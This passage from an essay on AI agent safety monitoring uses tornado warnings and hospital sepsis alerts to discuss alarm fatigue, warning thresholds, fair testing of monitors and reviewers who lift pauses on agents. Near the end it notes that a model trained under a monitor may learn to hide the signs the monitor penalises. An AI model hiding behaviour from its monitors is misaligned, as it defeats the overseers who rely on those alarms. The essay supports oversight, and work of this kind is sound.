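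Surveys rely on self-reports, so they cannot establish whether false alarms lead to deaths. The casualty study measures the relevant outcome but cannot show why casualties changed. Together, they make it plausible that false alarms cause harm, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

People who review alarms about AI agents could be more vulnerable to this effect than residents are. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so 3,014 tornado warnings a year is roughly one per county, although some counties get many more. A reviewer who handles five alarms an hour sees 40 in an eight-hour shift and usually learns the same day which were false. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents also suggests that reviewers are vulnerable.

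### What happened when forecasters raised the threshold

After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri, forecasters seem to have become more reluctant to issue warnings. The National Weather Service issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes. Its average lead time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to nine in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *Tornado Warning Times Decline Everywhere but Kansas* (2017), though a government forecaster quoted there said almost all the drop was for weaker tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause of the decline in performance, but they cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), whose figures are consistent with an effort to reduce false alarms.

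Gerard (2026), a retired NWS meteorologist, offers another explanation in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, arguing that the agency stopped treating warnings as its first priority once officials thought it had solved the problem, and that training declined. The two explanations could both be true. Gerard's matters to anyone running a monitor because a higher threshold and a less skilled team can produce the same fall in detections.

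Simmons sees merit in the higher threshold. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, he repeats that deaths are more likely where false alarms are common. But nobody knows whether the change saved lives overall, because the NWS has no official measure of deaths prevented and no data on how the public responds to its warnings. A company can avoid this problem by recording whether each alarm was true and what its reviewers did after it.

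Asking people how many false alarms they would accept is a poor substitute for measuring how they respond to them. In a report on fiscal year 2005, the National Weather Service wrote that emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times. That year, 77% of tornado warnings were false and the average lead time was 13 minutes, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006). The casualty study, which covers almost the same period, suggests that people may have been less tolerant in practice than the surveys implied.

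Better evidence can improve lead time and accuracy together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared severe thunderstorm warnings from 2014 to 2022 under different radar settings. When the radar rescanned the lowest part of the sky more often, forecasters detected more storms, raised fewer false alarms and warned earlier. Because the study used past records, forecasters may have chosen those settings on days when storms were easier to see. But the result fits the theory of sequential detection, in which more information from each observation shortens the delay at any given false alarm rate.

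Forecasters have also made each false alarm less disruptive. Until October 2007, they issued tornado warnings for whole counties. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that people spent 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under these warnings between 1996 and 2004. The NWS now issues warnings only for the storm's likely path, so fewer people have to interrupt what they are doing. A company can similarly limit disruption by pausing only the agent that triggered the alarm, unless it has reason to think other agents share the fault.

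### Sepsis alerts and what staff already know

Hospital staff more closely resemble the people who review an AI monitor's alerts, because they receive alerts all day and have other work to do. Sepsis can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records for signs of it.

A widely used sepsis model from the medical records company Epic did badly in outside tests. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Just 7% of the sepsis patients had been flagged by the model but not given antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert could have helped most.

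Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested whether the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. The model scored 0.87 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing, when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 0.5 when they counted only those made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection. The model had apparently learned in part from signs that doctors were already worried. Epic has since revised the model, so these results describe an earlier version, but the testing error is easy to repeat. If the record of an AI agent's run includes an engineer asking why a table has disappeared, a monitor that reads the question will seem to have detected the deletion itself. A fair test uses only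 the part of the record from before anyone noticed the problem.

A system called TREWS, which asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert, had better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals. Among 6,877 sepsis patients flagged before they had received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a lower in-hospital death rate than the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or nearly a fifth lower in relative terms. But confirmation times were not randomized. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster when the diagnosis was obvious or the ward was quiet, and either could improve survival by itself.

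A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that alerts can help. Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched on sepsis alerts in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order, and compared about 60,000 patients before and after. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. The software used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. A simple alarm can evidently save lives if staff act on it, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from earlier notice and how much from closer attention to patients.

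### How agents differ from storms and patients

A company can pause an AI agent automatically when a monitor raises an alarm, whereas forecasters cannot stop a tornado while people decide whether to believe the warning. A reviewer who has stopped trusting the monitor therefore no longer delays the stop. But the reviewer still decides when to lift the pause, and someone who has released 200 harmless agents in a row may release a harmful one after only a glance. Companies that run test alarms should therefore record how often reviewers wrongly lift a pause, as well as how slowly they respond.

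A tornado takes the same path whether or not anyone issues a warning, so forecasters soon learn which of their warnings were false. If a safety monitor pauses an AI agent before it does anything harmful, nobody sees what the agent would have done. The team can recover some of this information by letting a sample of paused agents continue in an isolated copy of the system, where deletions and messages have no real effect. Doctors have a similar problem with hospital alerts, because treatment may prevent the illness that would have proved the alert right, and they can't observe how the same patient would have done without treatment.

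A forecasting method that worked on last year's tornadoes will probably work on next year's, apart from changes in climate and equipment, because storms do not adapt to being detected. An AI agent's behaviour can change with a single model update, and a model trained in an environment where a monitor penalises certain signs may learn to hide them. Simmons and Sutter used decades of stable records to estimate the effect of a few extra minutes of warning, but a company may have only months of data before its agents change.
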